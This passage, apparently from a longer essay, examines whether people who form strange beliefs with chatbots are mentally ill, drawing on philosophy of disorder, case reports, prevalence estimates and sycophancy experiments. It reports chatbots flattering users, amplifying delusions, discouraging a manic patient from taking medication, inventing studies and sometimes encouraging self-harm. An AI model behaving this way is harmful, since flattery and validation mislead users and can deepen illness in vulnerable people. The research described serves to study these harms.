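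By Boorse's standard, the average shift towards conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' persuasion experiments looks like the ordinary human response to plausible evidence, not a fall below typical functioning. The participant who ended up almost certain about chemical spraying may be an exception. The shift may not be a disorder on Wakefield's definition either, because a mechanism that produces a false belief from false evidence may be working as it evolved to. On Bolton's definition, someone persuaded in this way would have a disorder if the belief caused distress they could not manage. That diagnosis might help them get treatment, but it could also direct attention to the person when the fault lies in the software.

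### Dysfunction without harm, and harm without dysfunction

These cases suggest treating dysfunction and harm as separate questions. Dan Stein and colleagues, whose work Vacca and colleagues summarise, sort disputed diagnoses in a similar way. Some involve harm but little evidence of dysfunction, and others the reverse. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The person is worse off | The person is not worse off |
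|---|---|---|
| **A mental mechanism has failed** | A woman with severe depression can no longer work or enjoy anything | A man with schizophrenia hears commands from God but functions well and feels no distress |
| **No mental mechanism has failed** | A woman stops taking her heart medicine because of convincing but invented evidence, and has a stroke | Harold is content with his false theory |

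The man who hears commands comes from *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, which presents him as a problem for diagnosis. Harold's place in the table is based on the assumptions that his mind works normally and that he loses nothing important because of his hobby.

In another invented case, a woman asks a chatbot about the side effects of her heart medicine, and it describes several studies that do not exist. She looks them up and finds websites, also written by AI, that repeat the results. Her doctor is on holiday and she can't ask him, so she stops taking the pills. She has reasoned about as well as most careful people would, and no psychiatrist would find a disorder in her, but she is far worse off than she would have been without the conversation. A change of belief can therefore badly harm someone who has no mental disorder.

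The man who hears commands shows that a person can also be disordered without being harmed, at least if disorder means dysfunction, as it does for Boorse. Wakefield could reply that a disorder must be harmful by definition. But then nobody can use a diagnosis to find out whether a person has been harmed, because they would have to establish the harm first. Requiring only that the dysfunction typically does harm doesn't solve the problem either, since it may do none in a particular case. Dussault (2021), in *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values*, adds that what is harmful seems to vary between people much more than what is disordered. A slight tremor could end a surgeon's career and hardly bother a radio presenter, but a doctor would give both the same diagnosis.

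A diagnosis also describes only the person's present state, not how their life would otherwise have gone. If someone had a severe disorder for years before using a chatbot, the diagnosis would be correct, but we could not infer from it what the chatbot did.

People also seem to separate some of these questions in ordinary judgement. Varga, Latham and Stegenga (2025), in *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire*, asked people about short invented cases of low desire. Its cause affected whether they called it a disorder, and how the person in the case felt about it affected whether they thought medicine should intervene. If people judge beliefs in the same way, they may call a strange conviction an illness when a brain condition produced it but not when a chatbot did, even if the damage is equal.

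### Does a lasting harmful belief prove that something has failed?

A defender of the disorder test can accept that the woman with the heart medicine is not ill but object that she is a special case. She had one false belief and would have dropped it as soon as her doctor returned. Owen kept his belief while he lost sleep and left his job. The defender argues that the mechanisms of belief exist to guide action, and that sound mechanisms should detect when a belief is wrecking a person's life, so if the belief stays, some part of them must have failed. Serious and lasting harm from a belief would then always involve a dysfunction, and the lower left cell of the table would contain only brief accidents.

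This is a reasonable suspicion, but persistence alone doesn't prove a fault. A mechanism can fail to achieve its purpose because of its input. A healthy eye, for example, sees nothing in a dark room. If Owen asked the chatbot about every doubt and it told him each time that he was right, the evidence that reached him supported the theory. The losses don't show that the theory is false either, since many people have lost sleep and money over ideas that turned out to be correct.

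A better test is how the person responds when good evidence does reach them. Corrections worked on the volunteers in the conspiracy experiments, so they could evidently still revise their beliefs. A man who has spent three weeks on his theory and risked his career for it may find it much harder to give up.

Even stubborn resistance to good evidence is common in people whom nobody considers ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research suggesting that ordinary prejudices and superstitions are hard to distinguish from clinical delusions in how people adopt and maintain them. It also mentions evidence that some unwarranted optimism may be part of good mental health. If this research is right, such stubbornness is typical of the species, and Boorse could not call it a disease. To call it a disorder, Wakefield would have to show that evolution designed the mind to be less stubborn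 than most minds are.

The objection also wrongly implies that some political dissidents are disordered. A dissident may go on criticising the government after losing her job and her freedom. Her belief lasts, it makes her life much worse, and she will not give it up. If that were enough to establish a dysfunction, the DSM's exclusion for political deviance would cover only people whose opinions did them no harm.

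The objection is still right that a dysfunction is more likely when a person keeps a belief despite serious losses and clear contrary evidence, so a clinician should look for one. No blood test or brain scan can yet confirm a mental disorder, so the clinician must rely on other signs, such as whether the person also reasons badly about unrelated subjects, or whether the conviction weakens once they learn how readily the chatbot praises other people's theories. Whether the person has a disorder may also change over time. Owen's judgement could have been sound when he began and become impaired after many nights without sleep, in which case the harm came before the disorder.

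## Are people who form strange beliefs with a chatbot mentally ill?

Newspapers often describe cases like Owen's as "AI psychosis". In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality, usually through delusions, hallucinations or very disorganised thinking. In the cases doctors and journalists have reported, delusions are common but hallucinations are not, so "AI-associated delusion" is a more careful term. It means a delusion that appears or grows stronger during sustained AI use, whether or not the AI caused it. The term still implies that the belief is a delusion and not just a mistake, and psychiatrists have never agreed on exactly how to tell the two apart.

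### What is a delusion?

Psychiatrists usually identify a delusion by three features: the person is sure of the belief, keeps it despite strong evidence against it, and believes something that others find implausible. The DSM's glossary defines a delusion as a false belief that is based on faulty inference and held despite obvious proof to the contrary, excluding beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out that the current edition's description of schizophrenia no longer requires delusions to be false, and instead calls them "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

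Each feature has exceptions. A man can have a delusion that his wife is unfaithful, which is plausible and may even be true. A patient's conviction can rise and fall. Plenty of healthy people ignore the evidence against their prejudices and superstitions. *Expressivism About Delusion Attribution* (Wilkinson, 2020) quotes the psychiatrist Tony David, who concluded that "we are left with a shambles" after finding problems with all the usual definitions.

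Philosophers therefore dispute whether a delusion differs from an ordinary irrational belief in kind or only in degree. Some say in kind, because people with delusions often don't act as believers would. In Capgras delusion, a person insists that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, but may be friendly to the supposed impostor and never search for the missing spouse. Gregory Currie suggests that delusions are imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs. Those who say the difference is only in degree reply that hypocrites don't act on their beliefs either, and that many people do act on their delusions. Owen has left his job for his theory, so Currie's argument hardly applies to him.

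Delusions might also have distinctive causes. The psychologist Brendan Maher held that a delusion is a reasonable explanation of a very strange experience. After certain brain injuries, for example, a familiar face no longer feels familiar, which would make sense if the person were an impostor. But other people with apparently the same damage never form the delusion, so many researchers think something must also go wrong in how people with the delusion weigh explanations or give them up. As far as we know, Owen had no strange perceptions, but he did have a strange experience. For three weeks, a fluent and apparently expert reader told him that he had found new physics. On Maher's view, his belief could have been a reasonable response to misleading evidence, at least at first.

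According to Wilkinson, Kengo Miyazono uses Wakefield's idea of harmful dysfunction to argue that typical delusions are pathological because they involve a malfunction that does harm. Miyazono does not assume that all delusions are like this, so on his view Harold could be deluded without being ill. This test is hard to apply, partly because a delusion's harm is hard to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has believed for years that he is a famous broadcaster, and who might become suicidal on learning that he has been unwell, so losing the delusion could be worse for him than keeping it. The malfunction is also hard to identify, because the reasoning biases that researchers find in people with delusions occur in everyone else too.

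Dominic Murphy thinks that we diagnose a delusion when our ordinary understanding of why people believe things can't explain the belief. A mother who refuses to accept overwhelming evidence that her son is a murderer is irrational, but few people would call her deluded, because we understand why she can't accept it. By this standard, whether Owen counts as deluded depends on how much the observer knows. His family may find his certainty baffling, but someone who has read three weeks of praise in his chat history may find it easy to understand. Lisa Bortolotti and Matteo Mameli object that our ordinary understanding can also explain many clinical delusions, once we know what the person has experienced.

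Wilkinson draws a more radical conclusion from the failure to define delusion. He argues that when we call a belief a delusion, we are mainly marking it as suspect, not describing the person who holds it. This is more like calling an act wrong than like saying that a player is below a team's minimum height. His view would explain why every definition has counterexamples, since people object to beliefs for many different reasons. It would also explain how two people could agree on all the facts about Owen and still disagree about whether he is deluded.

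Wilkinson says his view doesn't undermine careful diagnosis, and it doesn't have to. Even if the word "delusion" expresses disapproval, it is a matter of fact whether Owen sleeps and whether he can still consider that he might be wrong. These facts are more useful than the word for deciding whether he needs a doctor.

### What doctors have seen

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and had never had psychosis or mania. After losing a lot of sleep while on call, she started using OpenAI's GPT-4o to try to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it listed traces of his life online, said that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric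 hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

She recovered with antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. The delusion returned three months later, after she had stopped that medication, gone back on a prescription stimulant and slept little while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Based on the chat logs, Pierre and colleagues think that GPT-4o helped to form the delusion the first time. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests that her other risk factors mattered a great deal. These included the stimulant, the lost sleep, a history of depression and a tendency towards magical thinking.

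*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case complicated by drugs. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had become perfect and that scientists should study it. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it told him that his brain was "finally unboxed", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic drug, which he then refused in the emergency department.

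Shah and Morrin think the recreational drugs are the more likely cause of his illness. The chatbot could still have harmed him, because talking a manic patient out of treatment may leave him worse off, whatever caused the mania.

Case reports can't show how common such episodes are. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) searched Danish psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. According to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*, the search covered about 54,000 patients and allowed for misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

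These numbers are hard to interpret because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, and may be more likely to record a patient's chatbot use when it seems to be causing trouble. Østergaard accepts that knowledge is still limited, but told Aarhus University in *New research* that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched notes on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They included only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28, or 61%, were in their first psychotic episode. The share was 18% among patients whose notes mentioned harmless uses of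 AI, such as finding recipes, and 29% among those who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases. In 18, it had worsened existing symptoms. Twenty-five of the 28 people had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had been hospitalized for psychiatric reasons. The cases therefore don't show that chatbots made 17 healthy people psychotic. A psychotic episode can begin well before the person first sees a doctor about it, and someone having a first episode may already have had another mental illness. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

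Everyone in the study had a psychotic disorder, so it can't show what share of people who form strange beliefs with a chatbot are ill. It would not include someone like Harold, who goes to work and sees no psychiatrist.

### How common is it?

OpenAI, which can look at a much larger group, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of its users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

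OpenAI warns that such signs are hard to detect and that its methods also flag some people who are well. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. Suppose that 100 people in a million are psychotic, and that a test detects 90 of them but also flags one healthy person in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 healthy people, ten times the number of real cases. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. People with psychosis use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else, and some of them would have been just as ill without it.

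The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count people whose friends had noticed a change. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends. He received 4,156 replies, which reported 77 cases. Assuming that each reader had about 150 such people, he calculated:

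77 ÷ (4,156 × 150) ≈ 1 in 8,000

Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and he rounded the result to about 1 in 10,000 people a year. To check the method, he also asked respondents how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the rates he got were close to the known ones.

Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough to classify. Alexander set aside six that did not sound like psychosis, such as those of people who treated an AI as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60 into groups.

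- Nineteen people already had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder with psychosis.
- Nineteen had other risk factors, such as using drugs that can induce psychosis or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- Sixteen had no reported risk factors and had picked up odd ideas but remained mostly normal.
- Six had no reported risk factors and now seemed fully psychotic.

Counting only the last group lowers the rate to about 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate depends on six people Alexander never met. The readers were not a random sample of the public, most were not trained to recognise psychosis, and Alexander classified their descriptions himself. He put people in the groups without risk factors if the reader mentioned none, but a reader may not know about a friend's past diagnosis or drug use. The check with names is also less reassuring than it looks, because people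 may not know their friends' secret beliefs as well as they know their names. Alexander offers his numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whatever the cause | 7 in 10,000 |
| Olsen and colleagues | Danish psychiatric patients whose notes suggest possible harm from chatbots | 7 in 10,000 |
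| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients at one American centre whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Alexander, broad definition | People who showed signs of AI psychosis, according to someone close to them, in a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Alexander, strict definition | The same, but only those with no reported risk factors who seemed fully psychotic | 1 in 100,000 |

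The rates describe different groups over different periods, so they can't be compared directly or taken to confirm one another.

### The sixteen who became cranks

Alexander's sixteen cranks are the closest real counterparts to Harold. Such a person might have taken up eccentric mathematics, become very interested in crystals, or decided that an AI had "awoken" and was really talking to them. Among people with no reported risk factors, cranks outnumbered cases of apparent psychosis by 16 to 6. If that is roughly right, a previously healthy person who forms a strange belief with a chatbot is more likely to become a crank than to become psychotic. Hospital records would miss most cranks, which may be one reason doctors' accounts give a darker picture.

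People like this existed long before chatbots. Alexander describes a relative who is happily married, retired after running a successful business, and has his own theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. The relative had the theory before he used AI, which only made it easier to research and write about. Alexander also gets plans for perpetual motion machines from people with decent jobs who apply to his grants programme. He thinks chatbots bring such tendencies into the open because they help with the work and, unlike most friends, always agree.

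The sixteen may still have been harmed. "Mostly normal" is a friend's impression, and the survey had no questions about money, marriages or wasted years. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* discusses chatbot users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences, which can badly unsettle them even though doctors do not recognise these experiences as mental illness.

Someone who lives a normal daily life may still have a mental disorder. People with delusional disorder have persistent delusions but often keep functioning well, as Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) note in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Tong and colleagues also distinguish psychosis from "overvalued ideas", which a chatbot may reinforce without the person becoming psychotic. A friend's short description would rarely be enough to tell an overvalued idea from a delusion.

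### How a conversation could strengthen a delusion

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what people and chatbots write to each other in these cases. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with their own.

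About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots flattered or agreed with the user in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Some exchanges were dangerous whether or not the user had a disorder. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of cases, and in about 10% they encouraged or helped with self-harm.

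Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses for most of their 19 participants. They also left out chat logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of contented heavy users. We therefore don't know whether the participants received more flattery than other users do or responded to it differently.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose a mechanism that they call the amplification spiral. In Owen's case it might work like this:

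1. Owen describes his theory in excited, technical language. The chatbot adopts his vocabulary and style, which makes the conversation feel like one between colleagues.
2. The chatbot builds on his ideas and makes them more detailed. It might add equations and explain what the discovery means for his career. A friend would get tired or change the subject, but the chatbot carries on for as long as he likes.
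3. It agrees with him instead of testing the theory.
4. Owen is now more certain, and his next message shows it. There is some evidence that models flatter people more when they state their beliefs with more certainty, so the next reply may be even more supportive.

There is evidence for the separate parts of this mechanism. Wu and colleagues found that people who already held a view often became surer of it after an AI agreed with them. Kartik Chandra and colleagues used simulated conversations to show that a sycophantic chatbot could lead even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. This supports the idea that a mentally healthy person can become convinced of something false if their evidence is bad enough. But Augustin and colleagues call the combined mechanism a hypothesis and say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

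Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) trace a similar path from ordinary use to fixed belief in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. They cite a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who started using ChatGPT for his son's homework. Within three weeks, he was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he became paranoid and stopped sleeping and eating properly. They also point out that the illness may come first, and that someone in its early stages may turn to a chatbot more and more, which then makes the illness worse.

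Much of this evidence concerns GPT-4o. It accounted for 81% of the chats in Moore and colleagues' logs, and doctors at Vanderbilt recorded 24 of their 28 cases after its release. Clinicians working with OpenAI found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. But Moore and colleagues still saw flattery and delusional content in chats with GPT-5. The risk to someone starting a conversation today may therefore differ from the risk these studies describe.

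Some researchers compare the process to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. Typically one of them has a psychotic illness, and the other lives with that person, sees hardly anyone else and comes to believe the same things. Alexander says that separating them usually cures the second person. Someone whose main company is a chatbot also has nobody nearby to express doubt. But the chatbot has no delusion to pass on, so Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor. Alexander suggests that the idea starts with the user and comes back from the chatbot slightly stronger with each exchange.

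If chatbot users resemble the second person in a *folie à deux*, they should have few psychotic symptoms apart from the delusion and recover when the conversations stop. The rarity of hallucinations fits the first prediction. There is less evidence on the second. The man in Shah and Morrin's report improved after his care plan banned ChatGPT, but he had also stopped taking recreational drugs, started sleeping again and taken antipsychotic medication.

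An exciting conviction and lost sleep can also reinforce each other. Alexander suggests why this escalates in only a few people. Most of us feel more tired after a bad night and catch up on sleep. But some people, particularly those prone to bipolar disorder, feel less and less tired as they lose sleep, until they hardly sleep at all. An always-available chatbot could start this cycle by giving such a person a reason to stay up. But someone who is already becoming manic might talk to a chatbot all night because nobody else is awake. The woman in Pierre and colleagues' report had lost sleep before she first opened the chatbot, so it can't have started the cycle in her case, though it may have kept it going.

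### Four roles for the chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. Bergson and colleagues classified their 28 patients by these roles, and one patient fitted none of them.

| Role | What happens | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off new symptoms in someone who was healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | It worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
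| Co-author | It and the user develop a harmful story together, message by message | 0 |
| Object | The delusion is about the AI itself | 6 |

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes what may be an amplifier case. A 19-year-old man thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, but he improved little. He began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot.

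A chatbot can play more than one of these roles for the same person. In the first episode of the woman in Pierre and colleagues' report, ChatGPT acted more like a co-author. When she fell ill again, she believed that it was taking over her phone, which made it the object of a delusion. Bergson and colleagues found no chatbots acting as co-authors, which is surprising given how often the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs elaborated on users' ideas. A likely reason is that doctors' notes record what a patient believes but seldom how the conversation developed.

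Knowing which role the chatbot played helps to estimate harm, because it suggests how the person would have fared without it. If the chatbot was a catalyst, the person might otherwise have stayed well, and the harm could be the whole illness. If it was an amplifier, the person would have been ill anyway, and the harm is only the extra damage, which could still be severe. If it was only the object of the delusion, there may be no harm, since people had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and this person might have had one of those instead.

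### Owen and Harold

Suppose a physicist shows Owen and Harold the same mistake in their calculations. Harold can't answer the objection and admits he may be wrong, though he keeps tinkering. Owen decides the physicist is jealous, and the chatbot agrees.

By the DSM's description, Owen's belief now looks like a delusion and Harold's does not, because Owen's doesn't respond to evidence. This alone would be weak grounds for a diagnosis, since healthy people also dismiss their critics. Owen's sleep matters more for Wakefield's test, because a failure of sleep is easier to recognise than a failure in the mechanisms of belief. A doctor should ask whether Owen feels exhausted. If he does, he may just be overexcited and need rest. If he sleeps two hours a night and has never felt better, mania is a serious possibility. The doctor should also ask about drugs, earlier episodes and illness in the family.

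Leaving his job shows that Owen's life has changed, but how he left is more informative. Someone who resigns with savings and a plan to return is taking a risk that many inventors take. If Owen stopped turning up, or can no longer do the work, he would also meet Derek Bolton's standard of disabling distress. Harold sleeps, works and can doubt his theory, so he has no disorder by any of these tests.

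The tests would give different results for a slightly different Harold, who is content and works as usual but can't take any objection seriously. He would fit the DSM's description of a delusion, and a psychiatrist might consider delusional disorder. Wakefield would first ask whether a mechanism had failed and whether the failure was harmful. Bolton would find no distress or disability to treat. Some of the people in Alexander's group of sixteen may be like this.

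Both theories are false, so their falsity doesn't help to distinguish the two men. Even if physicists confirmed Owen's theory of gravity ten years later, it wouldn't matter much to the diagnosis. During those three weeks he would still have been sleepless and unable to consider that he might be wrong, and a doctor who saw him then would have had the same reasons to worry.

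## Can a change be harmful if the user is happy with it?

Harold is content with his false theory of gravity and has no disorder, so anyone who thinks the chatbot harmed him has to show that his life is going worse in some other way. He says it is going well, and his word counts for a lot under the wellbeing test. If someone feels better, keeps saying so over months or years, and copes well with work and other people, others need a strong reason to call the change a harm.

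This presumption appeals to people who fear paternalism, which is interfering with someone for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Experts have also been badly wrong about contented people, for example when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder. Someone who finds amateur physics or AI partners absurd could easily mistake their distaste for concern for the user.

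### Three theories of wellbeing

Whether a reason is strong enough depends on what wellbeing is. Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* defines hedonism as the view that "the only thing that is good for any being is pleasure". For a hedonist, it matters that Harold's theory is false only if the mistake brings him less pleasure or more pain, for instance if he shows the theory to physicists and they laugh at him. A hedonist can still say that a happy person has been harmed, because he might have been happier without the chatbot. Harold might have joined a cycling club and enjoyed that more.

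According to the desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. In the usual version, they must actually get it, not just believe they have. So if Harold wants above all to explain gravity, he is doing worse than he thinks, but if he mainly wants an absorbing hobby, he has what he wants.

Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement, health and often pleasure. Harold's theory is not knowledge or much of an achievement, though he may have learned some real mathematics while working on it. A list theorist would have to weigh these considerations against his enjoyment and explain to Harold why the list applies to him.

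### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses, people would plug in for life and forget they had done so. If only experiences mattered, plugging in would be an excellent choice. But when Dan Weijers put the 1974 version to students, 84% were against plugging in. Many philosophers have concluded that contact with reality is good for us in itself.

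Hedonists reply that people give these answers for other reasons, which may include a preference for whatever situation they are already in. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already connected to the machine, only 13% chose reality. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55% thought she should choose the more pleasant life. Many people also don't accept the terms of the story. About a third of those who refused to plug in gave reasons it rules out, such as a worry that the machine would break down.

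Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman avoids some of these problems. The businessman believes that his family loves him and that his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. His life feels exactly like that of a man whose family and colleagues are sincere, yet it seems worse. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suggest that moral judgement affects our answer, because the life with sincere relationships contributes something to the world and the deceived life does not. This reply works less well if we consider only his marriage. A husband whose wife secretly despises him may contribute as much to the world as any other husband, but few people would want to be him.

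The desire theory explains this easily, since the husband wants his wife's love and doesn't have it. But the machine is a problem for the desire theory too. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) questions the common view that the example refutes only hedonism. One difficulty is that some people want to plug in, and the desire theory implies that their lives would go better inside.

Harold's position is less serious than the husband's because Harold's mistake concerns one interest, not his closest relationships, and he could check his theory with a physicist. Still, the chatbot's praise is like the colleagues' respect in that Harold enjoys it partly because he thinks he has earned it.

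### When false beliefs help

Many contented people hold flattering false beliefs that AI did not cause. In 1988, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They called these beliefs positive illusions and thought the illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively. If Taylor and Brown were right, correcting Harold might leave him worse off.

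Later research was more mixed. In 1995, Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder compared how people described themselves with how others described them, and found that those with inflated self-images tended to have poorer social skills. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer followed university students who overrated their academic ability. These students did not get better grades than others, and their self-esteem and interest in their studies declined over time. But when Michael Dufner and colleagues combined 299 samples in 2019, they found that people with inflated self-images were generally more satisfied with life and less depressed. Strangers tended to like such people, but people who had known them for a long time liked them no more than they liked anyone else. So an illusion can make a person feel better while doing harm mainly to their relationships, which a survey of their mood would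 not measure.

Bortolotti (2015), in *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia*, argues that some delusions have benefits. Before a delusion forms, ordinary events may seem full of hidden significance, which makes the person anxious and unable to concentrate. The delusion explains these experiences, which eases the anxiety and lets the person pay attention to other things and start learning again. Bortolotti calls a delusion "epistemically innocent" if it brings a significant benefit related to knowledge, not just comfort, and no other explanation available at the time would have brought that benefit.

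She also describes people whose delusions seem to make their lives more meaningful. Simon, a lawyer whose colleagues were threatening him with legal action, came to believe that patterns of candle wax on his Bible were messages about his special role. These messages gave him strength, and he continued to function well. In a study by Glenn Roberts, patients with elaborate delusions scored higher on a test of purpose in life than rehabilitation nurses and trainee Anglican priests. Wellbeing tends to fall as patients lose their delusions and realise that they have been ill.

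Bortolotti does not recommend delusions. She says they make most sufferers unhappy, and that the harm they do to knowledge probably outweighs their benefits, because the person interprets each new event to fit the delusion. The benefits also depend on how bad things were before. A delusion may be better than unbearable confusion, but there is no sign that Harold was confused or anxious before he started working on gravity, so his theory would have to leave him better off than an ordinary life would.

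### Why approval is a poor measure

AI companies often ask users to rate answers, but experiments on sycophancy give several reasons not to treat a high rating as a sign that the conversation did the user good.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed them were about one point more convinced that they were in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they thought the answers were better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, in which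 people imagined themselves on the side of a quarrel that online readers had judged to be in the wrong.

None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot, so disapproval may have caused part of the difference. (The researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval.) Refusing to apologise also doesn't always leave someone worse off. Some of the 800 may have been right, and the researchers did not track what happened to their friendships.

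Flattery can also make people more confident without making them better informed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. A chatbot that looks for an example to fit this guess might offer 8-10-12. That sequence also fits the true rule, so it can't expose the mistake.

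Worse, it can make a perfectly rational person more confident in the wrong rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the guess is right ÷ chance of the evidence if the true rule is right)

Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20 and the person thinks the chatbot picks its examples at random. Only 8 sequences fit the narrow guess, while 1,000 fit the true rule if numbers can repeat and come in any order. The chance of seeing 8-10-12 is then 1 in 8 under the guess and 1 in 1,000 under the true rule, so the odds in favour of the guess rise by a factor of 125. The person is wrong to assume that the example was random, because the chatbot chose it to match the guess.

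In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random sequences of even numbers found the rule. Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to flatter found it, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was told to be agreeable. The task took about five minutes, but Harold may have spent months collecting examples that fit his theory.

People often don't recognise flattery as a bias. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Yet people saw these chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation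 made the chatbots enjoyable. We can therefore tell little from whether a user enjoyed a conversation about how it affected their opinions. Warnings may not solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but didn't reduce its effect on them.

Making a chatbot more accurate can lower users' approval of it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accurate version was right 82% of the time and the ordinary one 60%. But people who discussed policy or drafted emails with the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying, though their emails were no better or worse. Sharma and colleagues similarly found higher approval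 ratings for real conversations with Claude that risked disempowering the user.

Most of these studies measured people once, straight after a conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had none. The results depended on the measure:

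- After each conversation, people with the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood than those with the other chatbots.
- Over the three weeks, their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of the other chatbot users.
- They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others.

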